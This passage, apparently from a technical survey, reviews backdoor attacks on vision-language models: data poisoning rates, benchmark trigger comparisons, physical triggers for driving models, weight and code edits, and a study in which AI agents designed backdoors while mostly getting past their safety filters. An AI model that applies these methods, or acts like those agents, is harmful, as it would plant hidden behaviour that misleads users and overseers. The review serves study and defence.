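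Such mismatches also happen by accident. Zhong and colleagues mention children who call a bus a car, and blurry photos in which a laptop resembles a tablet. Accidental mismatches give the attacker more victims but less control over who sees the target output. Developers might also find the backdoor during routine testing, since POPE and similar benchmarks ask about objects that are not in the picture.

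Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*, use an object in an ordinary photo, such as a surfboard, as the trigger. A small classifier estimates how strongly the object is present in each training picture, and the attacker inserts the target phrase into the captions of the highest-scoring pictures. At a poisoning rate of 1% in a dataset of 20,000, the attacker would alter the captions of the top 200.

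An outsider could prepare such a dataset, but the published attack also assumes access to the training. It gives the poisoned examples extra weight so that the backdoor doesn't fail at low poisoning rates. Its success rates therefore don't show how well the data would work in someone else's ordinary training run. A second attack in the same paper depends even more on that access. During training, it suppresses the internal signals associated with cats, which makes the model replace "cat" with another word even though no training caption mentions a cat.

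The backdoor in *Hidden Ads* is designed to activate only when an input combines a subject such as food with a request for a recommendation. The model then answers the question correctly and adds a slogan for the attacker's website. So that neither condition is enough alone, the training data also include food questions without a request for a recommendation, requests for recommendations about other subjects, and questions with neither. Only the examples with both contain the slogan.

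Yao and colleagues varied the number of these examples while fine-tuning InternVL3-2B, a small open VLM.

| Examples with the slogan | Poisoning rate | Slogan when both conditions hold |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.0% | 61% |
| 100 | 3.9% | 86% |
| 400 | 14.1% | 94% |
| 756 | 23.6% | 97% |

In a separate test, the slogan appeared in 2% of answers to requests that had nothing to do with food. The success rate was 76% when food appeared only in the picture and 98% when the question mentioned it too. For all three models and all three subjects tested, accuracy stayed within three points of what models fine-tuned on clean data achieved.

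They present this version as an attack by someone who runs the training and distributes the model. But the training uses the standard loss, so an outsider could supply the same data. *Shadow-Activated Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* describes an earlier attack that inserted promotional slogans and added a method for controlling the model's attention during tuning. Yao and colleagues found that methods of this kind brought no consistent benefit.

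### Why a poisoning rate needs a count

Similar poisoning rates can produce very different results. The plain patch almost never worked when 0.25% of the examples in VL-Trojan's dataset contained it, but it worked up to 97% of the time at a rate of 0.2% in the set of 350,000. The first rate amounts to 58 poisoned examples and the second to 700. The experiments differ in other ways too, but this twelvefold difference is the most likely explanation.

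VL-Trojan's main results also suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the fine-tuning data. With the same 116 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time whether they made up 0.5% or 0.16% of the data. Carlini and Terzis found a similar pattern in pre-training.

The rate matters more to someone inspecting the data. The last column of the next table gives the calculated chance that a random sample of 100 training examples includes at least one that is poisoned.

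| Attack | Poisoned examples | Rate | Success rate | Chance of a poisoned example in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-Trojan, descriptions | 23 | 0.1% | over 80% | 10% |
| VL-Trojan, differences | 116 | 0.16% | 99.98% | 15% |
| Domain-shift study, mixed data | 700 | 0.2% | up to 97% | 18% |
| VL-Trojan, descriptions | 116 | 0.5% | 99.8% | 39% |
| *Hidden Ads*, food | 25 | 1.0% | 61% | 63% |
| Shadowcast, Trump to Biden | 50 | 1.4% | over 95% | 76% |
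| *Hidden Ads*, food | 756 | 23.6% | 97% | nearly 100% |

The inspector would also have to recognise the example as poisoned, which is much harder with Shadowcast than with a photo of a dog labelled as a banana. The success rates come from different models and tasks, so ranking the triggers requires a common test, such as the *BackdoorVLM* benchmark by Li, Li and colleagues (2025).

### Ordinary training, but no filter

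Attacks in which the attacker runs the training don't settle whether a backdoor needs a special loss. When VLOOD was trained with only the standard loss, its target phrase often appeared in responses to clean pictures too. But VL-Trojan and *Hidden Ads* show that, with well-designed data, the standard loss can produce a backdoor that responds only to its trigger. One difference is that half of VLOOD's examples contained the trigger, compared with less than 1% of VL-Trojan's. *Hidden Ads* used a larger share than VL-Trojan, but its data also included many near misses that taught the model when not to add the slogan.

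These experiments still favour the attacker, because the researchers also acted as the victim and trained on every poisoned example. A developer who filtered the data first might remove enough poisoned examples to stop the attack, depending on the attack's design.

VL-Trojan's examples should be among the easiest to catch, because their answers don't fit the pictures. Many image datasets already go through a CLIP filter that removes badly matched captions. Liang and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, looking for pictures whose embeddings lie close to each other but far from the rest. Their trigger produces this pattern, which makes the backdoor easy to learn but also makes the examples stand out.

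In *Hidden Ads*, the answers are correct and the pictures are unaltered, but every poisoned answer ends with the same sentence, so a simple search for repeated sentences would find all 756. Questions that don't match the picture are harder to filter out, because a question about a red curtain in a photo of a white one looks like an ordinary annotation mistake. A filter would have to look for the target output instead.

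Shadowcast's examples are the most likely to pass a human check, although Xu and colleagues had people rate only the poisoned models' answers, not the training pairs. An automatic filter might catch more of them. If it used the same encoder as the attacker, an altered photo of Biden would have an embedding close to that of a Trump photo, so the altered photo might match its caption poorly.

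## Which triggers work when all are tested the same way

*BackdoorVLM* is the broadest test of these triggers under the same conditions. It runs twelve attacks on the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. Three of the attacks put the trigger in the text, five in the image and four in both.

### The common test

The team assembled about 20,000 clean examples: captions, short questions with answers, and dialogues about pictures. They added about 200 poisoned examples (roughly 1%) and trained on the whole set twice. In the main runs, they trained the projector and the language model with the ordinary loss and kept the vision encoder frozen.

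They tried each attack with up to five targets and counted successes by simple rules.

| Target | A triggered answer counts as a success if it |
|---|---|
| Refusal | matches a fixed refusal word for word |
| Added sentence | ends with a fixed sentence |
| Jailbreak | opens with a fixed phrase of agreement to a harmful request |
| Concept swap | has "banana" in place of "car" |
| Different picture | mentions the Mona Lisa |

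The jailbreak rule checks only the opening words of an answer, not whether the rest would help anyone do harm. The training data for this target also included harmful requests without the trigger, each paired with a refusal. That probably explains why the fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 could comply less often than the original, even with a trigger present.

### Results with 200 poisoned examples

The table gives success rates in percent for seven of the twelve attacks. In each cell, the first figure is for LLaVA-1.5 and the second for Qwen2.5-VL.

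| Trigger | Refusal | Added sentence | Jailbreak | Concept swap | Different picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up word | 100 / 99.9 | 100 / 100 | 99.7 / 100 | 73.0 / 77.5 | 98.4 / 99.0 |
| Sentence after the question | 100 / 100 | 100 / 99.6 | 99.9 / 100 | 53.1 / 18.2 | 99.7 / 99.6 |
| Small patch | 0.0 / 5.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 32.3 / 37.2 | 17.1 / 19.9 | 0.6 / 3.0 |
| Wave pattern over the whole picture | 0.0 / 14.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 34.6 | 25.1 / 23.4 | 8.6 / 4.5 |
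| Cartoon blended into the whole picture | 97.3 / 64.3 | 93.5 / 29.9 | 95.4 / 69.0 | 70.2 / 36.3 | 93.8 / 72.2 |
| Whole picture replaced | 99.9 / 94.9 | not tested | 99.7 / 100 | not tested | 98.9 / 79.1 |
| Made-up word and small patch | 100 / 100 | 99.2 / 99.9 | 99.9 / 99.6 | 77.5 / 38.8 | 98.7 / 98.5 |

Text triggers worked almost every time on four of the five targets. On the concept swap, their success rates ranged from 18% to 78%. That target is harder for every kind of trigger because the model has to answer the question normally and change one word wherever it appears, whereas for a refusal it only has to learn one fixed text.

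The patch and the wave pattern mostly failed, and their jailbreak and concept-swap figures overstate how well they worked. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL both partly learned to write "banana" for "car", but not to do so only when the patch was present. LLaVA-1.5 made the swap in 17.1% of answers with the patch and 11.2% without it, and Qwen2.5-VL in 19.9% and 7.9%.

Shadowcast, which has no trigger, never turned "car" into "banana" in either model. The team suggests that Shadowcast works better with similar concepts, and a car and a banana have little in common. A separate comparison by Liu and Zhang is consistent with this. Shadowcast made LLaVA-1.5 describe dogs as a cat 86% of the time, but 3.4% of the time when they built the poisoned examples from random photos instead of dog photos.

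### Small patches and whole-picture patterns

The team concludes that VLMs are more sensitive to text than to images. As with the earlier attacks, the likely reasons are that a rare word has few other associations and a small patch may hardly change a frozen encoder's output.

The wave pattern also covers the whole picture but failed about as badly as the patch, so coverage alone isn't enough. The blended cartoon has recognisable content, which the encoder learned to represent during pre-training, while a regular wave may change the embeddings much less. In the domain-shift study, the blended pattern also worked far better than a change to the picture's low frequencies.

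The team also made heat maps of the encoder's attention for two pictures. With the patch, attention concentrated on the patch, and with the blended cartoon it was spread out. They suggest that the model can recognise the cartoon from any part of it, so it has less to learn. Two pictures are weak evidence for this, although the idea fits the success rates.

The patch's position may also have made the task harder. The benchmark team put the patch in a random place in each picture, whereas VL-Trojan's patch stayed in one corner. Carlini and Terzis found that a fixed corner worked better with fewer than about 300 poisoned examples, and the benchmark used 200. But they trained CLIP from scratch, so their result may not apply to the benchmark.

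### When text and image triggers are trained together

In four attacks, every poisoned example contained both a text trigger and an image trigger. On the refusal, added-sentence and jailbreak targets, the text trigger alone succeeded at least 98% of the time and the image trigger alone at most 4% of the time. Training with both triggers therefore didn't make these backdoors require both, which an attacker might want.

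VL-Trojan, one of the four attacks, produced the refusal every time with its text trigger alone. This supports the earlier suspicion that the text was mainly responsible for the attack's success when the patch was designed for the wrong encoder.

The two triggers always appeared together in the training data, so the models were not trained to require both. The team therefore repeated the test with extra examples that had only one trigger and a normal answer. The table shows the results for the refusal target.

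| Attack and model | Extra examples | Text only | Image only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-Trojan, LLaVA-1.5 | no | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
| VL-Trojan, LLaVA-1.5 | yes | 9.3% | 0.0% | 98.8% |
| Word and plain patch, LLaVA-1.5 | no | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Word and plain patch, LLaVA-1.5 | yes | 79.1% | 0.0% | 81.7% |
| Word and plain patch, Qwen2.5-VL | no | 99.8% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Word and plain patch, Qwen2.5-VL | yes | 9.8% | 0.0% | 93.6% |

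The team stresses that text alone still worked better than the image alone, but the gap between "text only" and "both" is more informative. LLaVA-1.5 had clearly learned to depend on the patch when it was VL-Trojan's designed one, and Qwen2.5-VL did so even with a plain patch. So text dominates partly because of how the poisoned data were put together. The extra examples also doubled the number of training pictures with a patch, which may have helped.

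Text dominates in some image-editing models as well. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When One Modality Rules Them All*, measured each trigger's contribution with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among several contributors. With two triggers, it averages what a trigger adds on its own and what it adds when the other is already there:

text's share = ½ × [(text only − neither) + (both − image only)]

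The same calculation works for the benchmark's success rates. In the Dual-Key attack with the concept swap as the target, LLaVA-1.5 produced the target output for 1.0% of inputs with neither trigger, 22.6% with the text trigger, 9.7% with the image trigger and 36.4% with both. Adding the text trigger raised the rate by 21.6 points without the image trigger and by 26.7 points with it, so the text's share is the average, about 24 points. The image's share is about 11 points. This is one of the few cases in which the image contributed much.

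Wang and colleagues used a different score, based on how much closer the edited picture was to the attacker's target than to the normal result. Over 18 settings, the text trigger's share ranged from 0.74 to 1.00 and the image trigger's from 0.004 to 0.14. The image trigger contributed little even when training examples contained one trigger or the other instead of both, so a lack of one-trigger examples can't explain the result. The image trigger may have been harder for this model to learn.

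The pattern may not hold for models that control robots, which *FlowHijack* (2026) describes as often guided mainly by vision and less sensitive to small changes in wording.

### Five times as many poisoned examples

To test whether the patch failed at a 1% poisoning rate because the encoder was frozen, the team trained different parts of LLaVA-1.5 and raised the rate to 5%, using about 1,000 poisoned examples instead of 200. The table gives the patch's success rates in percent.

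| Parts trained | Refusal | Added sentence | Jailbreak | Concept swap | Different picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 99.8 | 86.8 | 97.1 | 41.4 | 85.6 |
| Language model | 99.6 | 91.6 | 97.1 | 64.0 | 45.7 |
| Language model and projector | 99.3 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 64.8 | 59.5 |
| All parts | 99.9 | 100 | 99.7 | 77.1 | 98.4 |
| Language model and projector, by LoRA | 99.5 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 82.3 | 93.6 |
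| All parts, by LoRA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 21.1 | 99.9 |

Raising the poisoning rate above 1% with the encoder still frozen increased the patch's success rate on refusals from 0.0% to 99.3%. The failure at 1% was therefore due to the poisoning rate, and freezing the encoder does not protect against a patch. More passes through the data at the 1% rate also made the patch work better on refusals and other targets that mainly concern the text. The patch's success seems to depend on how often the trigger appears during training, which a higher poisoning rate also increases. However, the patch remained unreliable on the concept swap and the different picture even after five passes.

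The other image triggers improved too. With 5% of examples poisoned, the wave pattern produced the refusal 98.8% of the time, up from 0.0%. On the different-picture target, the wave pattern reached 92.3% and the blended cartoon 98.1%, both well above the patch. So the choice of image trigger matters most when the attacker can poison only a few examples or is aiming for the different-picture target.

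Which part of the model was trained mattered little for refusals but much more for the two visual targets. Training only the encoder worked better than training only the language model for making LLaVA-1.5 describe another picture, probably because the encoder supplies the language model's image input. Training the language model worked better for the concept swap, where the model has to change a word in its answer.

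Small differences in the table mean little. In another set of 5% runs, apparently with the same parts trained, the patch succeeded 71.7% of the time on the concept swap, compared with 64.8% in the table, and 65.4% on the different picture, compared with 59.5%.

The LoRA results for the concept swap are harder to explain. Training all parts with LoRA gave a success rate of 21.1%, but the model also made the swap in 12.8% of answers without the trigger. BadToken, which trains all parts the same way, did no better, with a success rate of 25.7% and swaps in 20.3% of answers without the trigger. But in Yuan and colleagues' own tests, BadToken had worked far better with all parts trained than with the encoder frozen.

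The training settings are a likely cause, because the benchmark used common settings where it could and its team notes that different training strategies need different settings. Question-answering scores fell from 76.7 to about 72 when the team trained all parts by LoRA, and to about 65 with BadToken's objective, so the training may have damaged the model. The runs are good evidence that an attacker can put a backdoor in any part, but they don't show which part is best.

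### Why BadVision scored 52.7%

BadVision worked on nearly every picture in Liu and Zhang's own tests, but in the benchmark it succeeded only 52.7% of the time on the different-picture target. It preserved LLaVA-1.5's normal performance better than the other training methods did. The backdoored model scored 76.5 on question answering, compared with 76.7 for the original.

In Liu and Zhang's own examples, LLaVA described photos containing the trigger as a painting of a smiling woman, possibly the Mona Lisa, so the choice of the Mona Lisa as the target picture probably doesn't explain the poor result.

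The choice of questions may explain BadVision's result on the benchmark. Liu and Zhang asked for captions, which normally name the main subject, while the benchmark used varied questions about the original photos. If the question is what colour the bus is, and the backdoor makes the model process the photo as the Mona Lisa, the model might answer "brown". That would count as a failure even though the backdoor had worked. The other attacks trained the model to point out any mismatch between the question and the target picture, then describe the picture. BadVision can't do this because it doesn't train the language model.

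The trigger may also have differed from BadVision's usual one. The team says it used the same small patch as the image trigger for all methods in these runs, but also that it used BadVision's official code, which creates its own faint noise. If the patch replaced that noise, it would probably lower BadVision's rate, because the method relies on a trigger designed for the encoder.

Ordinary training of the encoder alone reached 85.6%, so a backdoor there can pass this test. Ordinary training adjusts the encoder based on the language model's final answer, so it favours any embeddings that lead to a mention of the Mona Lisa. BadVision only makes the encoder's output resemble its output for the target picture. The 52.7% therefore shows that BadVision does less well on a different task, and it is weak evidence against Liu and Zhang's own figures.

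### Newer models

It is hard to generalise from two models of 7 billion weights each, especially since their results differed so much on the blended cartoon trigger. The 5% runs covered only LLaVA-1.5. The team also lists the benchmark's limited support for testing defences as a limitation. A trigger's high score therefore doesn't indicate whether a developer could find or remove the backdoor.

In *Under the Skin*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to plant text backdoors in 13 public models, including members of the newer InternVL-3 and Gemma-3 families. They kept only the combinations of model, trigger and target in which the trigger had a measurable effect, so their results show that text backdoors are possible in these families but not how often an attempt succeeds. They also found that a backdoor planted through text can be activated through images.

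*Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* reports high success rates even with image triggers that were not in the model's training data. Fainter triggers activated the backdoor less strongly, which is a problem for an attacker who wants the trigger to be invisible, especially if a camera has to capture the trigger.

### Triggers in front of a camera

The benchmark's image triggers were all digital. A physical trigger looks different depending on the lighting and the camera's angle and distance, and part of it may be hidden.

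In BadCLIP++, Liang and colleagues tested physical triggers on CLIP-type encoders. They printed the triggers of six attacks as stickers, put them on more than ten kinds of object, including fruit, dishes and food packages, and photographed them with two phones. They also rotated, bent and partly covered the stickers. The encoders had learned the triggers only from digital pictures and received no further training. The BadCLIP++ attack had a 65% success rate in this test.

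An ordinary object can also be the trigger. In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) used a traffic cone, a football, a balloon, a rose and a fire hydrant as triggers. Their attacker trains the VLM and supplies it to the maker of a self-driving system. To avoid photographing hundreds of staged scenes, they used an image-editing model to add the object to existing road pictures and a language model to rewrite the driving advice. They paired each altered picture with the original and its normal advice, so that the object was the main difference between them.

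The altered model advised sudden acceleration 92% of the time when a pedestrian held a red balloon, and in 0.3% of real-world pictures without the trigger. These figures describe the model's written advice, which a car's other software would still have to act on.

The surfboard in Shen and colleagues' attack is a physical trigger in the same sense, since it was in front of the camera when the photo was taken. They trained only the part between the encoder and the language model, so this kind of trigger can also work with a frozen encoder. *FlowHijack* extends object triggers to robot control. Its triggers include a potted plant in the background and a person wearing a watch, and its demonstrations include both simulations and a real robot arm.

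Objects probably make better triggers than printed patterns, because the encoder learned in pre-training to recognise things like balloons from many angles and in many kinds of light, but didn't learn to do this for an attacker's pattern. The balloon's 92% and the sticker's 65% can't confirm this, since they come from different models and tasks.

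## Planting a backdoor by editing, without training

Unlike the attacks described so far, model editing plants a backdoor without training on examples. Researchers use the term for at least three methods: adding a lookup table to the model, calculating new values for one of its weight matrices, and adding a step to the program that runs it. Editing the weights doesn't change the model's structure, so the altered file loads with the official code. The other two methods need extra code, which the attacker must also get users to run.

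### A lookup table inside the image encoder

*Backdoor in Seconds* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proposes an attack called EDT, for "efficient, data-free, training-free". EDT assumes an attacker who can download a model and change its structure, but lacks the resources to train it and has never seen its training data.

When a vision transformer first computes an embedding for each patch, the result depends only on the patch's own pixels, so a grey square gets the same embedding in every picture. Later layers mix information between patches, which would make the square harder to recognise. EDT therefore puts its table directly after the first step. Each entry in the table has three parts:

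- the key, which is the embedding of the trigger patch
- the location, which is the trigger's position in the grid of patches
- the value, which is the set of embeddings for a whole target picture, such as a photo of a cat

For each new picture, the table compares the patch at the stored location with the key. If their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold, the table replaces the entire picture's embeddings with those of the cat photo. Otherwise, it passes the picture on unchanged. The rest of the model works normally in both cases. BadVision also makes a model process the wrong picture, but it requires fine-tuning the encoder, while EDT uses an explicit rule.

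To create an entry, the attacker runs the trigger and the cat photo through the first layer and stores the results. This takes no training pictures, and the paper lists the attack's training time as zero hours. The attacker can also add several entries. With grey, green and blue squares as three separate triggers, the attack still succeeded every time on ImageNet.

The standard trigger is a plain 32-by-32-pixel square in the bottom right corner, covering about 2% of the usual 224-by-224-pixel picture. Guo and colleagues tested it on an ordinary vision transformer (ViT) that classifies images and on two versions of CLIP. The attack's success rate was 100% for every model and dataset. The table gives accuracy on clean pictures.

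| Model | Dataset | Original model | With grey trigger | With white trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Ten kinds of object | 98.60% | 98.60% | 97.92% |
| ViT | Traffic signs | 93.38% | 93.38% | 91.50% |
| ViT | ImageNet | 80.31% | 80.31% | 79.09% |
| CLIP, vision transformer | Ten kinds of object | 88.70% | 88.70% | 88.38% |
| CLIP, vision transformer | Traffic signs | 32.76% | 32.76% | 32.76% |
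| CLIP, vision transformer | ImageNet | 63.05% | 63.05% | 63.05% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | Ten kinds of object | 68.67% | 68.67% | 67.47% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | Traffic signs | 35.18% | 35.18% | 33.99% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 59.51% | 59.51% | 58.14% |

The grey square did not reduce accuracy, while the white one reduced it by up to 1.9 points. Some ordinary photos already have a plain white patch in the bottom right corner, which the table wrongly matches to the trigger. Very few have a plain grey patch there.

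EDT also worked on BLIP, a captioning model. On clean COCO photos, the edited model's captions scored the same as the original model's on all five measures. When the trigger was present, its captions got the highest possible scores when compared with the attacker's caption, "a cat laying on a couch", so the model apparently wrote that sentence every time. An edited image generator that makes variations of a given picture produced cats when the picture contained the trigger.

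### How much the EDT results prove

A square inserted into the image file produces almost exactly the stored key, and the model then receives the same cat photo whatever the original picture showed. The attack should therefore succeed every time if the model recognises that photo, and never if it doesn't. A 100% success rate confirms that the rule works as written, whereas a 99% rate for BadEncoder, a trained backdoor, measures how well a network learned to generalise from examples. The traffic-sign results need more explanation than the paper gives, because the paper names "cat" as the target throughout and traffic signs have no such class.

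Guo and colleagues state that EDT outperforms the best earlier attacks, but they ran the earlier attacks only on image classifiers without a text encoder. On the ViT, TrojanNet, which attaches a small trained network to the model, also succeeded 100% of the time on all three datasets and lowered accuracy by at most 0.8 points. Ordinary fine-tuning succeeded 98% to 99% of the time.

The paper doesn't compare EDT with any other attack on CLIP, on the grounds that image-text datasets are too hard to poison. That reason doesn't apply to BadEncoder, which the paper cites, because BadEncoder needs only unlabelled images and had already worked on CLIP. A direct comparison would probably have shown similar success rates, with EDT needing far less computing and losing slightly less accuracy.

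The paper also claims that EDT can improve a model. EDT's table can hold harmless entries that replace the embeddings of an unfamiliar kind of picture, such as a pencil sketch, with those of a photo of the same thing. On a set of sketches, this raised the ViT's accuracy from 41.65% to 50.29%. The paper calls this a 20% gain, but that figure is relative, and the increase is 8.6 percentage points. CLIP gained about one point, from 44.59% to 45.57%. The paper does not explain how it kept the sketches stored in the table out of the test set, and if the test included them, even the larger gain would mean little.

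The improvement gives the attacker an innocent reason for including the table. Without one, the table could give the backdoor away, because anyone who compares the model with the official architecture will find an extra component containing stored embeddings. They could then remove the backdoor without knowing the trigger, since EDT leaves the original weights unchanged and deleting the table restores the original model.

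### The smallest change to a weight matrix

An edit to the weights adds no component. Each layer of a transformer contains weight matrices, and a matrix W turns an input vector h into an output vector Wh. Suppose an attacker knows that the trigger produces the input t at some layer, and wants the layer to add y to its normal output whenever that happens. The attacker then needs a change ΔW for which

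ΔW t = y

Many matrices satisfy this equation. The best choice is normally the one with the smallest sum of squared entries, because it disturbs other inputs least.

One can find it row by row. The first row of ΔW, multiplied by t, has to give the first number in y, and the same goes for the other rows. Any row can be split into a part that points along t and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles makes the row longer but contributes nothing to the product with t, so the shortest row has no such part. Each row is therefore a multiple of t. For the row that has to produce the number y₁, the multiple is y₁ / ||t||², where ||t||² is the sum of the squares of t's entries. Stacking the rows gives

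ΔW = y tᵀ / ||t||²

Here y tᵀ is the grid of numbers you get by multiplying every entry of y by every entry of t. It is called a rank-one matrix because multiplying it by any input vector gives a multiple of y. A LoRA file whose two thin matrices are one number wide has the same form, but its numbers come from training rather than directly from a formula.

Take t = (2, 0) and y = (0, 3). Then ||t||² = 4, and the change is

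| | First input number | Second input number |
|---|---|---|
| First output number | 0 | 0 |
| Second output number | 1.5 | 0 |

The trigger's input, (2, 0), now adds 1.5 × 2 = 3 to the second output number, as intended. The input (1, 4) overlaps with t because its first number isn't zero, so it adds 1.5 × 1 = 1.5, half the full effect. The input (0, 4) doesn't overlap with t, so the layer's output for it is unchanged.

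The partial effect on (1, 4) is a problem for the attacker, because the edit will also shift the output towards y for clean pictures that overlap with t. A good t points in a direction in which ordinary inputs have almost no component. It also has to be nearly the same for every input that contains the trigger, or the edit will work on only some of them.

### BadEdit: the method's origin in language models

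*BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to treat planting a backdoor as a model-editing problem. Earlier researchers had used similar formulas to change single facts in a language model. A fact can be tied to one internal vector, such as the one for "the CEO of Apple", but a trigger word produces a somewhat different vector in each sentence. BadEdit therefore calculates one change that fits several sentences containing the trigger.

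Its formula also takes account of ordinary inputs. For a single trigger vector k and a wanted change r in the output, the main part is

ΔW = r kᵀ (C + k kᵀ)⁻¹

The matrix C measures how strongly ordinary text uses each direction. If C is negligible, the formula reduces to the rank-one edit above; otherwise, the edit avoids the directions that ordinary text uses most.

As an invented example, let k = (1, 1) and let C be the diagonal matrix with entries 9 and 1, so ordinary text mostly uses the first coordinate.

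| Input | Effect without C | Effect with C |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger, (1, 1) | 1.00 × r | 0.53 × r |
| Ordinary text, (3, 0) | 1.50 × r | 0.16 × r |

Without C, the ordinary input would activate the backdoor more strongly than the trigger would. With C, the trigger has about half the effect the attacker wanted, but more than three times the effect of the ordinary input. BadEdit adds a second term, calculated from clean examples, to protect the model's performance on the task under attack.

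The method still requires some optimisation. To find r, Li and colleagues search for the layer output that makes the attacker's answer most likely, then use the formula to change the weights. The search adjusts a few vectors, while fine-tuning adjusts up to billions of weights.

With 15 examples, the attack took 120 seconds on GPT2-XL (1.5 billion weights) and 380 seconds on GPT-J (6 billion). The trigger was a rare made-up word that made both models classify any sentence as negative. It worked 100% of the time, while the unedited models never classified these inputs as negative. On a task where the trigger had to make a conversational reply negative, it succeeded about 96% of the time.

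Fine-tuning GPT2-XL on the same 15 examples had a success rate of 74% and lowered the model's score on an unrelated question-answering test from 44.5 to 33.4, compared with 44.3 after BadEdit's change. This is good evidence that a calculated edit needs fewer examples than fine-tuning and has fewer side effects, at least in these two models, which are small by current standards.

Edits to the first ten or last five layers of GPT2-XL worked much less well than edits to the middle ones. Li and colleagues had to split the examples into batches and edit the model several times, because a single edit using all the examples gave lower success rates.

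### The same edit in CLIP, used for defence

In *Backdoor as Probe*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a rank-one edit to plant a backdoor in CLIP as a defense. They intended adversarial perturbations to trigger the backdoor, making the perturbations detectable.

They first made adversarial versions of 1,000 ImageNet photos and measured how each perturbation changed the input to one weight matrix in a middle layer of the image encoder. To get t, they averaged these changes into a single direction, kept only the part that lay in the 256 directions clean pictures use least, and gave it more weight where clean pictures were weakest. To get y, they started from the embedding of the caption "a white teapot" and again kept only the part that lay in directions clean pictures rarely use.

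They set the length of t to 5 and the length of y to 40, so by the formula each unit of input along t adds 40 / 5 = 8 units of output along y. A clean picture has very little input along t, so its output barely changes, while an adversarial picture has much more, which produces a clear signal. The defence measures this signal inside the layer, flags the picture if the signal exceeds a threshold, and tries to undo the perturbation.

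In a test with 1,000 clean and 1,000 adversarial photos, the signals of the two groups overlapped heavily before the edit and were well separated after it. The edit took 2.7 milliseconds on one graphics processor, apparently not counting the preparation, which includes making the 1,000 adversarial photos.

Over 16 datasets, the defence raised average accuracy on adversarial pictures from 1.0% to 52.3% but lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 63.6% to 61.1%. The defence also alters clean pictures that it flags by mistake, so this drop doesn't measure the effect of the edit alone.

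The experiment shows that a rank-one edit can make one of CLIP's layers respond strongly to a chosen internal signal and hardly at all to clean pictures. But Wang and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could use such an edit with a visible trigger. Their trigger is an average over many different perturbations, and a sticker would have to produce nearly the same internal change in every picture to work.

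The edit also does not need to make CLIP classify anything as a teapot, because the defence measures the signal inside the layer. Replacing the teapot with a sports car, a chair or a cat changed average accuracy by at most 0.2 points, so the target's meaning barely affects detection. An attack would depend on that meaning, and the change would have to persist through the remaining layers and move the final embedding towards the target's caption.

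### Weight edits designed by AI agents

*TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tests image triggers planted by changing only the weights, though in text-generating VLMs rather than CLIP. AI agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 designed the edits. Each agent could inspect the model, change its weights and measure the results, but the rules prohibited any training.

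The attacker downloads an open model, has an agent alter it, and publishes the result, perhaps under a similar name. An insider could also alter a model a company already uses. The attacker controls the images the model receives but not the text instructions, as when someone uploads an image to a website that uses a VLM to screen for harmful content.

The targets were three content-moderation models and two models that read text in pictures, each with 0.5 to 4 billion weights. The trigger was faint noise that changed each colour value by at most 4 on the 0-to-255 scale. It made the moderation models give the attacker's verdict in 93% to 100% of cases and the text-reading models write the attacker's chosen words in 78% to 100%. Accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed. ShieldGemma 2, one of the moderation models, scored 0.67 on a test of unsafe images before the edit and 0.67 or 0.68 after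 it, depending on the agent.

The smallest edit changed 0.0003% of a model's weights, which would be about 9,000 weights in a model of 3 billion. Each attack cost less than $30 in agent fees. The agents' process was more like a skilled engineer's trial and error than the single formula above. They ran the target model 2,200 to 3,600 times while testing their ideas, and a scoring program measured how well each candidate worked.

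Safeguards in the agents had a limited effect. In the moderation experiments, a safety filter stopped one of the six combinations of agent and model, and the other five produced a working backdoor.

Dabholkar and colleagues also asked an AI agent to look for backdoors by inspecting the weights without running the model. It flagged every backdoored model and none of the clean ones. This is encouraging, but the backdoored models were made from only five original models, so the true error rate is still quite uncertain.

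### A hidden step in the model's program

A model on a public website often comes with code that tells the computer in what order to use the weights, and a dishonest provider can add a backdoor to that code. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) study this threat in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*. EDT is a similar attack because its table also adds a rule to the computation, but its trigger is in the picture rather than the text.

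The attacker doesn't alter the training data or the learned weights, and has no access to the user's system after release. The added step does nothing until a chosen word or character appears in the text, then shifts the model's internal state towards a behaviour the attacker selected in advance. The user has to run the provider's code for this to work, but many legitimate models, including some from large companies, also come with custom code, so a request to run it is not a useful warning sign.

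When the question contained the trigger, Qwen3-VL refused to answer 100% of the time and LLaVA-1.5 about 99%. In a second experiment, both models called every harmful test picture harmless. In a third, they almost always identified cars of other makes as BMWs. Accuracy without the trigger stayed the same in all three.

The attack had worse side effects in image search. It was meant to make BLIP favour pictures of women, and it raised the share of women among the top results from 15% to 65%. But the share of searches that ranked the correct picture first fell from 35% to 12%. The researchers chose this attack strength as the best compromise because stronger versions produced even less relevant results.

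They also added the step to three image generators and prompted them with ordinary photo captions. Another VLM, used as a judge, classified 27% of the triggered pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 91% of those from FLUX.1 as containing violent content, compared with almost none without the trigger.

The choice of trigger limits what the accuracy figures show. In the refusal and harmful-picture tests, the trigger was the word "image". Asking the altered model "What is in this image?" would set off the backdoor, so a user would probably notice the refusals within minutes. For the image generators, Briglia and colleagues used a foreign letter that looks the same as an ordinary one, which users would hardly ever type by accident. The added step should work equally well with a rare trigger in a VLM, since it only checks whether the trigger is present, but the published accuracy figures come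 from tests with common words.

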